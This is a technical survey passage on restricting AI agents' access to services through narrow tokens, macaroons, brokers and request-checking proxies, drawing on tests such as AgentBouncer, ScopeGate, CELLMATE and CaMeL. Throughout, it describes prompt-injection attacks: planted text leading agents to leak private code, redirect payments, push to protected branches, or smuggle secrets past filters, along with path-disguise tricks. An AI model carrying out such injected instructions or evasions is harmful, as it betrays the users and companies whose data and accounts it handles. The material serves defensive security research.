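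### Service, lifetime and key

A token's audience is the service meant to accept it. A malicious service that receives a token meant for itself can't use it at other services if they check the audience. *Delegation Without Trust* reports that the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules require this kind of restriction, which stops a token for one MCP server from working at another. Restricting the audience doesn't limit misuse at the intended service, and in both the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations the data leaked without leaving the service.

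A short lifetime mainly protects against theft. Hartman cites an attack in March 2026 on LiteLLM, software that routes companies' requests to AI models and holds keys for many providers. The attackers added code that stole an estimated 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials from machines running the software. A token that expired within minutes would probably have been useless by the time anyone found it among the rest.

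A five-minute token still permits a deletion before it expires. At 60 requests a minute, a misled agent could send 300 requests in that time. The lifetime also matters little if the agent can get a new token at any time. Hartman requires an agent to prove its identity again for each new token, but a misled agent is still the same program and would pass, so something other than the agent has to decide whether the task still requires access.

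Jones and colleagues point out that exchanging a broad token for a short-lived one doesn't cancel the broad one. An agent that did the exchange itself and kept the original would still have all the access it had before. Revoking the original also doesn't automatically cancel a token already obtained with it.

Binding a token to a key, as DPoP does, stops a thief from using the token elsewhere but doesn't stop the holder from misusing it. A service can also tie a token to a network address, but agents that share a proxy usually share its address, so the address doesn't show which agent sent a request.

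### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

Each token exchange requires the authorization server's cooperation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, that any holder can narrow without contacting the service. The holder does this by adding restrictions, called caveats, and can't remove caveats already on the token.

This uses HMAC, a calculation that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Nobody can produce the right value without the key, and the value doesn't reveal the key. In the coding example, the steps would be:

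1. The code-hosting service chooses a random identifier and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), where K is a key that only the service knows. It gives the company a macaroon containing the identifier and s₀, which allows all 200 pairs.
2. The company adds a caveat by computing s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = web-shop"). The new macaroon contains the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The company adds another caveat that allows only reading, pushing and opening pull requests. It computes s₂ from s₁ in the same way, replaces s₁ with s₂, and gives the result to the agent.
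4. When the agent sends a request, the service starts from K and recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂. It accepts the request only if the last value matches and the request satisfies both caveats.

The agent would need s₁ to remove the second caveat, but it never received s₁ and can't compute it from s₂. It could add a caveat that allows deletion, but that wouldn't help because every caveat has to hold. The company must keep the original macaroon away from the agent, since anyone who has s₀ can start again without the caveats.

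A caveat can also require proof from another party. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a web forum can read and write 401 numbered blocks of data at a storage service. The forum derives a macaroon that lets a user read block 235 and do nothing else, and that requires recent proof from a separate authentication service that the user has logged in as "bob". The storage service doesn't need to know who Bob is or have any relationship with the authentication service.

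Birgisson and colleagues compare macaroons with two other ways to give someone limited access: forwarding requests through a proxy, or asking the service for a new, narrower credential. Deriving a macaroon avoids the delay of both. But a macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its caveats unless a caveat ties it to a particular user or machine.

The service also has to support macaroons, and Madden (2024), a slide presentation, gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. A service that adopts macaroons doesn't have to invent every restriction itself, because ordinary OAuth limits, such as a scope, an audience or an expiry time, can serve as caveats.

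### A broker that issues narrow tokens

Several proposals from 2026 combine these methods for AI agents. Two are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the IETF for discussion. Drafts are not standards, and they expire within six months unless updated or replaced.

Hartman's draft, dated 29 March and due to expire on 30 September, describes the proxy gateway discussed earlier but recommends a different design. A broker keeps the long-lived credential and uses it to get a short-lived, narrow token from the service. On GitHub, for example, the broker can request a token that covers only particular repositories. The agent holds this token and sends it directly to the service, so the design gives up some secrecy in return for a limit that the service enforces. The draft uses DPoP to make the token harder to steal.

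If a service can't issue short-lived tokens, Hartman's broker uses a proxy instead. As a last resort, it gives the agent the long-lived credential and schedules it to be revoked. Hartman calls this the weakest design, because the credential stays valid if the revocation fails.

The agent requests each token with a signed form that specifies the service, action, resource and lifetime, for example to post in one Slack channel within 60 seconds. The form also has space for a reason, which investigators can read later. The component that approves requests must ignore the reason, because a compromised agent could write whatever was most likely to succeed. The approving component never handles credentials, and a separate one issues the tokens. Hartman acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the issuing component could still intercept the long-lived credential while it is briefly in memory.

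### Narrow tokens that only a broker accepts

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a server that keeps the user's credentials and gives the agent a token only that server accepts. The token describes what the agent may do, in the RFC 9396 format. In one example, the agent may list and read files in one Google Drive folder, with at most ten calls. The draft recommends that the token expire after 15 minutes, and the agent must prove with each request that it holds the right key. The server checks the request against the token's description, calls Google with the stored credential and returns the response.

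This agent has narrow authority, but the credential that Google receives may be as broad as before. In the earlier notation, Sweeney's server makes P smaller but does not change R(t). If a bug in the server lets through a request outside the description, Google will carry it out. The draft also describes services accepting narrow tokens directly, but only as future work.

When an agent passes part of its authority to another agent, the server must check that the new token allows strictly less than the old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that no standard method exists for comparing two descriptions of what a token allows, because the fields mean different things at different services. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. Sweeney's server therefore needs separate rules for each service it supports.

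Sweeney also wants the server to sign a receipt each time an agent passes on authority. A standard exchanged token can list the programs that handled a request earlier, but Jones and colleagues say that services must not use those names in access decisions. In February 2026, someone reported a related weakness to the OAuth working group. A compromised program in the chain could combine a user's token with an agent's token from a different task and receive a correctly signed token for a delegation that never took place. The receipts let the server detect this mismatch.

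Involving a server at each step also lets the server withdraw authority quickly. Sweeney requires the server to cancel a token within one second and every token derived from it within five seconds. By contrast, a macaroon's holder can narrow it without telling anyone, so the service may not know which copies exist. Sweeney mentions several dozen other drafts on agents' identity or delegation, and it isn't clear which of them, if any, services will adopt.

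### Testing a broker

*Delegation Without Trust* goes further than the drafts by testing a working broker. The researchers, who work for the security company VotalAI, wrote the broker in about 160 lines of Python. When one agent delegates work to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the delegated task, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks this token at every tool call.

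The researchers compared the broker with a system that passed one broad bearer token to every agent. They simulated a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that tried to exceed its permissions, and a compromised sub-agent (an agent that works for another). The broker blocked all four attacks, which had all succeeded against the system with the broad token. A broker like this can stop a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something outside the delegated task. If the task includes deleting files, the broker will let the agent delete a file the user wanted to keep.

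The researchers also tried 11 attacks on the broker's own design, such as removing restrictions from a token or using one whose parent they had revoked, and none succeeded. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens they sent it. This test is useful for catching programming errors, but it adds little evidence about the cryptography, because a random guess would almost never produce a valid HMAC value.

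In a twelfth test, the attacker had a stolen token and could also present the victim's identity, and the token worked. The researchers expected this because the broker relies on a separate system to establish which program is calling.

They then created 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with the broad token could reach all 8,100, while one behind the broker could reach 1.5 on average. The 1.5 reflects the size of the simulated tasks, since the broker allowed exactly the actions in each task. More generally, the reach of a sub-agent behind the broker doesn't grow when the company adds tools and data.

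Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so the delay is no reason to avoid checking. But the tests used no language model or real service, and the researchers have not released the code. VotalAI also sells a product based on the same principles. The broker represents every request as a tool and a resource, and the researchers acknowledge that a real system would have to translate each tool call into that form correctly. As in Sweeney's design, the broker enforces the limits, so they don't apply if an agent can reach a service some other way with a broad credential.

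### When a narrow token isn't available

Some services issue only one kind of key, which allows everything the account can do. *Delegation Without Trust* cites another 2026 proposal, AC4A, which describes agents' access to APIs as all or nothing. If such a service offers accounts with fewer rights, the company can create a separate one for the agent. Otherwise, it has to rely on the proxy to refuse requests.

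Other services have scopes that are too coarse. If a code-hosting service has one scope for "write access to repositories", the company can't allow a push without also allowing whatever else the service counts as writing. RFC 9396 makes finer limits possible, but only for services that define and enforce them.

Developers also have to learn each service's descriptions separately, because the standard gives software no way to look them up. Another Internet-Draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), proposes one. It would also let an application find out when its description was insufficient and how to correct it.

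Even when a service offers precise limits, they can't help much if nobody knows what a task will require. Hartman notes that an agent may need to write to Slack for one task and administer GitHub for the next. The coding agent might discover that its bug comes from a shared library in a second repository, which the token with three pairs doesn't let it read.

The company could avoid this by issuing the token with 42 pairs, which lets the agent read everything, change only one repository, and delete nothing. But if the repository it can change is public, planted text could get the agent to leak private code from the other 39, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

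Alternatively, the company could start with three pairs and let the agent ask for more. The agent can't decide whether to grant its own requests, because text that persuades it to delete a repository could also persuade it to request permission first. A broker that grants every request automatically effectively gives the agent the broad token, while requiring a person to approve each request makes the agent wait. Under Hartman's draft, a request is refused if nobody answers within five minutes, so an agent that finds the faulty library at night may not be able to read it until morning.

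## Authorizing each request

Some services can't issue a token that covers a single branch, and some offer only one key for the whole account. A company can still limit its agent by having the proxy approve or reject each request before attaching the credential. In the earlier notation, this makes P smaller and leaves R(t) unchanged. The proxy can also enforce limits that the service doesn't support, such as a maximum payment or one pull request per task.

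### Complete mediation

The principle behind this is complete mediation. Mellafe Zuvic, citing Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, describes it as a policy check on every access to authority, not only when a developer sets up the system. Choosing an agent's tools is a check at set-up. It can establish that the agent may issue refunds, but each refund has its own amount and recipient, and the frameworks in Mellafe Zuvic's audit let the model choose both by default.

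"Every access" includes requests that try to avoid the proxy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway that authorizes agents' tool calls, ranks three ways to deal with them. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if the agent also has built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's. Putting the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway is safer. The strongest is to keep all secrets in the gateway, which replaces a placeholder with the real secret only after authorizing the call. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no secret to authenticate with.

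Hiding the token helps confine the agent once the proxy has rules to enforce, because an agent with its own copy could bypass those rules by sending a deletion straight to the code-hosting service. *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for using secrets on an agent's behalf, aims for the same arrangement. Under the protocol, even an agent completely controlled by planted text can only propose operations, and each one needs explicit authorization before anything uses the secret.

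### What the proxy needs to know

The proxy's decision on a request can depend on the caller, the action, the resource, the values in the request, and the task. When the coding agent pushes its correction, the action is a push, the resource is the web-shop repository, and the most important value is the branch name. The task determines which branch that should be. If the proxy ignores the values, it can't distinguish one branch from another. If it ignores the task, it has to allow pushes to every branch the agent might need for any task.

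Fernández-Fernández (2026) uses a similar list in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*. Knowing who an agent is, or that someone delegated a credential to it, isn't enough to establish that a particular request satisfies the policy in a particular context. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the same point about OAuth 2.1, the latest version of the standard. OAuth 2.1 lets a service confirm that a token is valid and has the right scopes, but not that the agent is using the token on the right target.

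A proxy that authorizes requests handles each one in this order:

1. It identifies the caller by something the agent can't choose for itself.
2. It parses the request into an action, a resource and values.
3. It compares them with a policy that the model didn't write and can't change.
4. It refuses the request if no rule allows it or if an earlier step failed.
5. It attaches the credential and forwards the request.
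6. It records the caller, the request, the decision and the result.

A refused request skips step 5, but the proxy still records it.

### Who writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic's payout example shows why the policy has to come from outside the model. Planted text can replace the merchant's account with the attacker's in a proposed payment, but it can't change the list of verified accounts that the proxy checks the account against, as long as the model can't write to that list. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even if someone prepares it in advance, and that the policy stay fixed during a conversation.

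NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for the company's OpenShell sandbox, is less strict. The proxy blocks a coding agent's push because the default policy only allows reading from GitHub. The user asks the agent what went wrong and copies its explanation to a second agent, which runs outside the sandbox and drafts a new policy. The user reviews the draft and applies it.

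If planted text had misled the first agent, its explanation could include a request for more access than the push requires. The user's review would then be the only protection. Copying the reason from the proxy's log, which the tutorial also shows, would be safer. The log gives the method and path of the refused request and shows that the policy, not a bad token, caused the failure.

Logs need protection too. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes a free tool from the security company Tuskira that records every refused call. The tool's demonstration set-up also stores the requests sent to the language model and the responses, up to one mebibyte each. These requests and responses can contain private code, but a company can turn off their storage with one setting.

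### Telling agents apart

A placeholder identifies which credential to use, but not which process is making the request. If the proxy attaches the real token to any request containing `__github_token__`, every process that can reach the proxy has the same authority. Some proxies, such as the one Kenney and colleagues tested, don't require a placeholder, so presumably any code running in the sandbox can use the token.

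Suppose the coding agent needs its three pairs and the company's documentation agent needs to read all 40 repositories. If the proxy can't tell the agents apart, it has to allow each of them all 42 pairs that either one needs. The coding agent can then read 39 unrelated repositories, and the documentation agent can push code.

In Tuskira's gateway, each agent sends a key and the name of a profile, which lists the tools the agent may use. The gateway checks both at the time of the call, before it attaches a credential, so it refuses a tool outside the profile even if the agent has read about it in planted text. But if an administrator hasn't bound the key to a profile, the caller can name any profile. A misled agent could then choose the most powerful one, and the gateway's check would still pass, giving the agent authority it shouldn't have.

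*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system for running coding agents in which the proxy identifies each agent by its connection. Each sandbox has its own entrance to the proxy, so a process can't pass as another agent by changing a header. On Linux, each sandbox's entrance is visible from the others, so every connection must also include its sandbox's random token.

Code inside one sandbox still shares one identity, so if the agent runs a downloaded script, the proxy can't distinguish the script's requests from the agent's. OpenShell's policies can partly address this by listing the programs that may use each rule. In NVIDIA's sample policy, only the git program may push through GitHub's git interface. This would block a script that tries to push through that interface directly, but the script could run git instead.

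Identity can also help the proxy take the agent's task into account. A company can give the agent a new identity for each task, attach that task's policy to the identity, and withdraw the identity when the task ends.

### What different rules can distinguish

Even when the proxy knows who is calling, its rules can only separate requests by the parts it examines.

| What the rule examines | What it can separate | What it can miss in the coding example |
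|---|---|---|
| Host | The code-hosting service from other sites | Every difference among the 200 pairs |
| Method and path | Reading from deleting, and one repository from another, if their methods or addresses differ | The branch, if only the body names it |
| Body and values | One branch from another, or a small payment from a large one | The same change made through an operation that the rule doesn't cover |
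| Named action | Commenting on an issue from adding an access key | Harmful text in a permitted comment |

A host rule doesn't rule out any of the 200 pairs because they all go to the same host. In Zhao's GitHub example, a token meant for work on one organization's repositories may also let the agent publish a gist, a piece of text with its own page. Requests for both go to api.github.com, so a misled agent could publish private code without breaking a host rule. Aegis OS can restrict the token to certain methods and to paths that begin with, for example, `/repos/acme/`.

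The proxy has to interpret the path the same way the service does. The path `/repos/acme/../../gists` begins with the permitted text, but each `..` means "go up one level", so the path leads to `/gists`. An attacker can disguise the dots by writing each one as `%2e`. Aegis OS converts paths to a standard form before it compares them. Similarly, OpenSSH's ssh-agent can restrict the use of a key only if it can parse what it signs.

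Zhao tested ten ways of misusing a GitHub token through the proxy. Four sent it to other hosts, four used a forbidden method or path on GitHub's own host, and two put secret material into otherwise permitted requests. Aegis OS refused all ten, but all ten succeeded with this component switched off. A rule that checked only the host would have stopped only the first four. Zhao wrote the attacks to exercise this component, so the test confirms that it works as designed but doesn't measure how well it would stop other attacks.

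### Many operations at one address

Path rules fail when a service accepts many operations at one address, as GitHub's GraphQL interface does. GraphQL is a language in which the caller describes the data or change it wants in the request's body, so reading an issue and deleting a branch can both be POST requests to `/graphql`. A rule on method and path can only allow both or refuse both.

NVIDIA's sample policy handles this by checking the operation in the request body. It allows all queries, which read data, and three kinds of change: creating an issue, updating one, and adding a comment. It explicitly forbids several others, including deleting a repository or a branch.

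But GitHub also has an older interface that gives each resource its own address. The sample policy allows every method on addresses under the chosen repository, including those where GitHub accepts requests to delete branches. So the policy seems to allow a deletion through this interface that it forbids through the newer one. The rule for GraphQL queries doesn't name a repository, so a query might be able to read any repository that the token covers, although the tutorial says that the policy denies access to unlisted ones. NVIDIA doesn't report testing either case.

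A third gap may come from a rule written for another purpose. The same policy lets Python programs connect to api.github.com to install packages, and lists no methods or paths for them. If OpenShell treats that omission as permission for any request, the agent could avoid the GitHub rules by sending its request from Python. An administrator therefore has to consider every way the agent could achieve the same effect.

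The tutorial doesn't hide the token from the agent either, since the user pastes it into their conversation. Only the policy limits what the agent can do with it. NVIDIA points readers who want automatic injection to a separate guide.

### Anthropic's check on branches

The sample policy's rule for pushing through git names a repository but no branch, because git puts the branch's name in the body of the request. The agent can therefore push to any branch the token allows, including the main one.

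Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that checks which branch an agent is pushing to. Anthropic built it for Claude Code on the web, which runs each session of its coding agent in an isolated cloud sandbox. The sandbox never contains the user's GitHub token. Instead, the git program in the sandbox authenticates to the proxy with a credential of limited scope. When the agent pushes, the proxy verifies this credential, checks the repository, and examines the contents of the push, for instance to make sure that it goes only to the branch configured for the session. The proxy attaches the real token and sends the push to GitHub only after these checks.

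The inputs to a decision include the limited credential, which identifies the session, and the configured branch, which ties the check to the task. A thief who copied the limited credential would still have to pass the same checks.

The proxy handles only git, whose format is well documented and changes slowly, so the parsing is manageable. A general proxy would need the same knowledge of every service the agent uses, the difficulty Hartman raised about proxy gateways. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use, but that figure measures convenience, and Anthropic does not report testing the git proxy against attacks.

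### Giving requests names

A policy written in terms of addresses and body fields is hard to read and easy to get wrong. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts a layer of names between the requests and the policy. The system is designed for agents that operate a web browser where the user is already logged in. The browser attaches the user's session cookie to each request, so the agent can use the account without knowing a password.

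CELLMATE, a browser extension, limits such an agent by checking HTTP requests, because a click that changes anything on a website normally sends the site a request. Rules about the clicks themselves make little sense, since a rule against clicking at a certain point on the screen means something different on every page. And when Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from navigating directly to a site, it reached the site through a search engine instead.

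Meng and colleagues describe an agent sitemap, a list used to interpret requests that names each security-relevant one. On GitLab, a code-hosting service, a POST request to `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key to the user's account. On Amazon, a POST request to a certain checkout address is named "PlaceOrder". A policy can then allow a named action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as a total of no more than $50.

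Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so to check that condition, CELLMATE has to read the total from the checkout page beforehand and keep the value up to date. An agent could also spend $98 without exceeding the limit on either order by buying two carts at $49 each. CELLMATE can count requests, so the policy can prevent this by allowing only one purchase.

Each task also needs a policy. CELLMATE uses a language model to select from policies that the website's developers or another trusted party wrote in advance. The model receives only the user's request and the list of policies, so text planted on a web page can't influence its choice. The user then confirms the selection. Three models from 2025 chose the right set of policies for at least 94 percent of tasks in each category. They did less well when they also had to fill in values, such as a spending limit. On 32 such shopping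 tasks, the best model got 31 completely right and the worst got 26.

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's enforcement on GitLab with 12 attacks from an existing benchmark. The benchmark's planted text rarely fooled the models, so the researchers wrote scripts that acted as a fully hijacked agent would. The scripts tried actions such as deleting projects, creating access tokens and registering an attacker's SSH key. The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it, so the policy allowed only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. In a separate test, it increased page loading time by 7.25 to 15 percent, depending on the size of the sitemap.

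All 12 attacks needed actions outside the policy, so the test shows that the enforcement works but doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted actions. Meng and colleagues say that CELLMATE can't prevent those. The result also depends on the sitemap, which covers 51 GitLab operations that they entered by hand. They write that if a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user is no better protected than without CELLMATE. A credential-injecting proxy would be safer if it refused any request that has no name in the sitemap.

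### When another model makes the decision

Policies for open-ended work are hard to write in advance because an agent fixing a bug may run tests, create temporary files and install packages that nobody anticipated. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) addresses this by having a second language model judge operations while the agent works.

AgentBouncer checks system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or delete a file. It also sends all network traffic through a proxy that examines the method, address and body of each web request. A fixed list of 60 rules allows common operations, and AgentBouncer reuses earlier decisions when an operation is repeated. The second model decides the rest based on whether the operation is safe and whether the task requires it. In an average run, it made about 8 of more than 28,000 decisions.

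One attack used a tool described as a format checker for code changes. It did check the format, but it also tried to delete a system file containing password data. Inspecting the tool call would have revealed only a harmless name and a file to check. AgentBouncer detected the attempted deletion and blocked it, and the agent still finished its task. In another attack, the second model allowed a program to read a configuration file, then blocked the web request that would have sent the contents to an unknown server.

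Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks, combining 85 harmful goals with four ways to deliver them. The attacks succeeded 99.41 percent of the time without protection and 10.59 percent of the time with AgentBouncer. On 85 tasks without an attack, the agent solved about as many with AgentBouncer (72.94 percent) as without it (71.47 percent), but the checks increased the average time per task from 60 seconds to 108.

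When Joos and Pradel removed the second model and refused everything outside the 60 rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24 percent of the tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about refusing requests by default, but it doesn't show that fixed rules can't work, because the 60 rules weren't written for any particular task and didn't let the agent save changes to the code it was supposed to repair. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks that follow a known pattern.

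Having a model authorize requests also brings back some of the original problem. The second model doesn't see the agent's tool output, but it does see the user's task and the agent's explanation of its actions, and an attacker may have influenced both. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.12 percent of the time, compared with 7.06 percent for the other attacks. Many of the successful attacks involved steps that looked harmless by themselves, such as reading a file.

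AgentBouncer also leaves credentials where the agent can read them and relies on its checks to prevent leaks. A credential-injecting proxy would add a second protection, because the agent couldn't leak a token it never had, even if AgentBouncer wrongly allowed a network request.

### A fixed decision procedure

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate takes the opposite approach and uses no model at all. It receives the name of a tool and the values that the agent's model has supplied, and follows this procedure:

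```
if the policy does not list the tool: refuse
for each value that the policy restricts:
    if it is not on the allowlist: refuse
if the tool moves money:
    if the amount is not a finite number
       from 0 up to the ceiling: refuse
if the tool needs an idempotency key and there is none: refuse
otherwise: allow
if any step causes an error: refuse
```

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service detect a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. ScopeGate takes the key from the application, not the model. The procedure checks only that a key is present, so the service must still detect reused keys.

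In the payout example, the tool is on the list but the attacker's account isn't, so ScopeGate rejects the request at the second check. But the procedure tests only values that the policy restricts, so if an administrator forgets to restrict the account, the model can choose any account.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 calls designed to get past it. Some replaced letters with lookalikes or added invisible characters. Others misspelled the tool's name, used the wrong type of data or left out the idempotency key. The final version of ScopeGate refused all 48.

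An earlier version of ScopeGate mishandled NaN ("not a number"), a value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number comes out false, so a program that refuses amounts greater than $500 won't refuse NaN. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be a finite number within the range, and NaN fails that test. The error is easy to make because refusing amounts outside the range and requiring amounts within it give the same result for every ordinary number.

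In a second test, a language model tried to get past ScopeGate over 40 rounds and was told the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed. Giving reasons for refusals can help an attacker, but it also helps an honest agent correct its request, which is why AgentBouncer reports refusals to its agent.

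These numbers are small. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, all 29 attempts would still fail about one time in 20. Real attempts aren't independent, and ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy, so it matters more whether anyone has thought of a call that would get through. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the 48 calls himself, and he says the results don't prove a bypass is impossible.

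There is even less evidence about how often legitimate calls are refused. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main comparison, but a system that refused a quarter of such calls would still allow all ten about 6 percent of the time. The experience with fixed rules described in AgentBouncer suggests that wrongful refusals deserve a larger test, because a company whose agent is constantly blocked is likely to loosen the policy.

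### Four requests from the coding agent

The coding agent's task is narrow enough for a fixed policy. It needs to repair a fault in the web shop's checkout, so the company might write:

```yaml
caller: coding-agent
task: repair-checkout
allow:
  - action: read
    repository: web-shop
  - action: push
    repository: web-shop
    branch: fix-checkout
  - action: open_pull_request
    repository: web-shop
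    from: fix-checkout
    maximum: 1
default: refuse
```

When the agent pushes its correction, the proxy identifies the agent by its connection, then reads the repository from the request's path and the branch from its body. One push can update several branches, so the proxy has to check each of them and refuse the whole push if any isn't `fix-checkout`. If they all match, the proxy attaches the token, forwards the push and records the result.

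The table compares this request with three others that planted text might cause, under three arrangements. In the first, the proxy hides the broad token and checks only the host. In the second, the agent holds a token limited to reading, pushing and opening pull requests in web-shop. In the third, the proxy hides that narrow token and enforces the policy. In all three, the service has no branch protection of its own.

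| Request | Hidden broad token | Narrow token, no request checks | Hidden narrow token with request checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to `fix-checkout` in web-shop | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Push to `main` in web-shop | Succeeds | Succeeds | Proxy refuses |
| Read the payroll repository | Succeeds | Service refuses | Proxy refuses |
| Delete web-shop | Succeeds | Service refuses | Proxy refuses |

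Hiding the broad token stops none of the three unwanted requests. The narrow token stops two of them but allows the push to `main`, because its permission to push covers every branch in the repository. Only the check on the request body blocks that push.

The company could get the same four results by putting the request checks in front of the broad token. With the narrow token, though, the service would still refuse to disclose the payroll repository or delete web-shop if the proxy made a mistake, such as misreading a disguised path. A push to `main` that the proxy allowed by mistake would succeed with either token, unless the company also protected that branch in the service's settings.

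## Harm that permitted requests can still do

Under the policy in the last example, the coding agent can still read the web-shop repository, push to `fix-checkout` and open one pull request. An attacker who misleads the agent can use all three permissions, and the proxy will attach the token each time.

### A harmful change on the right branch

Planted text in the bug report could lead the agent to add a line to its fix that sends customers' card numbers to an outside server. The proxy would forward the push because it comes from the right agent and goes to the right branch. A rule against such lines would be hard to write, because a working checkout also sends card numbers to an outside server, the payment processor's.

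The best defense is to have someone else read the change before it takes effect, which is why the agent's task ends with a pull request. A colleague may notice the extra line and refuse to merge the change. But reviewing every change takes time, and one bad line among several hundred is easy to miss.

Review can also come too late. If a push starts an automated build, the agent's code may run with the build's own credentials before anyone has reviewed it. The company can withhold credentials from builds of unreviewed branches, but then tests that need those credentials have to wait for the review.

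### Harmless requests that add up

A proxy that checks requests one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. In the GitHub demonstration by Invariant Labs, the agent had permission to read private repositories and to open a public pull request, and private data leaked only because it did both.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a similar combination. Their agent ran in a sandbox without network access, and a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests on its behalf, much as a credential-injecting proxy does. The agent was allowed to read a file containing a fake secret and to upload reports to one service. Planted text contained instructions to include the secret in a report. Other attacks were attempts to change protected files.

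| Protection | Harmful outcomes in 36 attacked runs | Tasks completed in 24 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Check on each proposed tool call | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 | 12 |
| Tool-call check, sandbox and outside program | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for lines from the secret file | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox alone cut off the network and blocked changes to protected files. No harm occurred, but every ordinary task that needed an upload failed. The outside program made those uploads possible again, but it also made some of the attacks possible because it checked each report's destination but not its contents. The search for secret lines missed two leaks in which the agent sent the secret's value without the name that preceded it in the file. In a separate test, the search also missed an encoded copy.

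Singh and Srinivasa then allowed only a few exact messages. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both harmless uploads because the agent had written a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. A version that accepted different ways of writing a line break allowed the harmless uploads and still blocked the attacks. These were small tests of one model, with each task run twice. The method also requires the company to know in advance everything the agent may legitimately send, which is possible for a status report but not for a pull request.

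### Tracking where data came from

Another approach is to record where each piece of data came from and who may read it, so that a check doesn't have to recognize a secret by its characters. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, does this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
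2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from other values keep track of those origins.
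5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the values and allows or refuses the call.

In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. A planted instruction to delete files does nothing, because the planning model never reads it and the second model can't delete anything. But a planted message could give a false address for Bob. The label shows that the address came from the channel, so a policy that accepts only addresses from trusted sources will block the message to Bob, even if the address really is his.

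CaMeL could have stopped the GitHub leak in two ways. A planning model asked to look at public issues would have had no reason to include the private repositories in its plan. If the user had asked for something from both, a policy could have used the label on the private text to keep it out of a public pull request.

This protection makes agents less useful and more expensive to run. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. CaMeL's policies and those of the researchers' own extension,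 CaMeLoT, both blocked 17 of these tasks.

CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps. For example, a security team may require a person's approval before an agent disconnects a computer. In one test, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this result because they chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

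### Later tests of CaMeL

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. They planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

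Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send each other instructions and untrusted data separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 percent with the fix, so attacks rarely exploited this gap even before the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

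Planning is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model has to prepare a plan with branches for whatever might appear. The system in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) kept up to 57 percent of the performance of the best models, but false information on the screen could still make the agent take a harmful branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) limited in advance what each branch could do. On that paper's own benchmark, no attacks succeeded and the agent kept 97 percent of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

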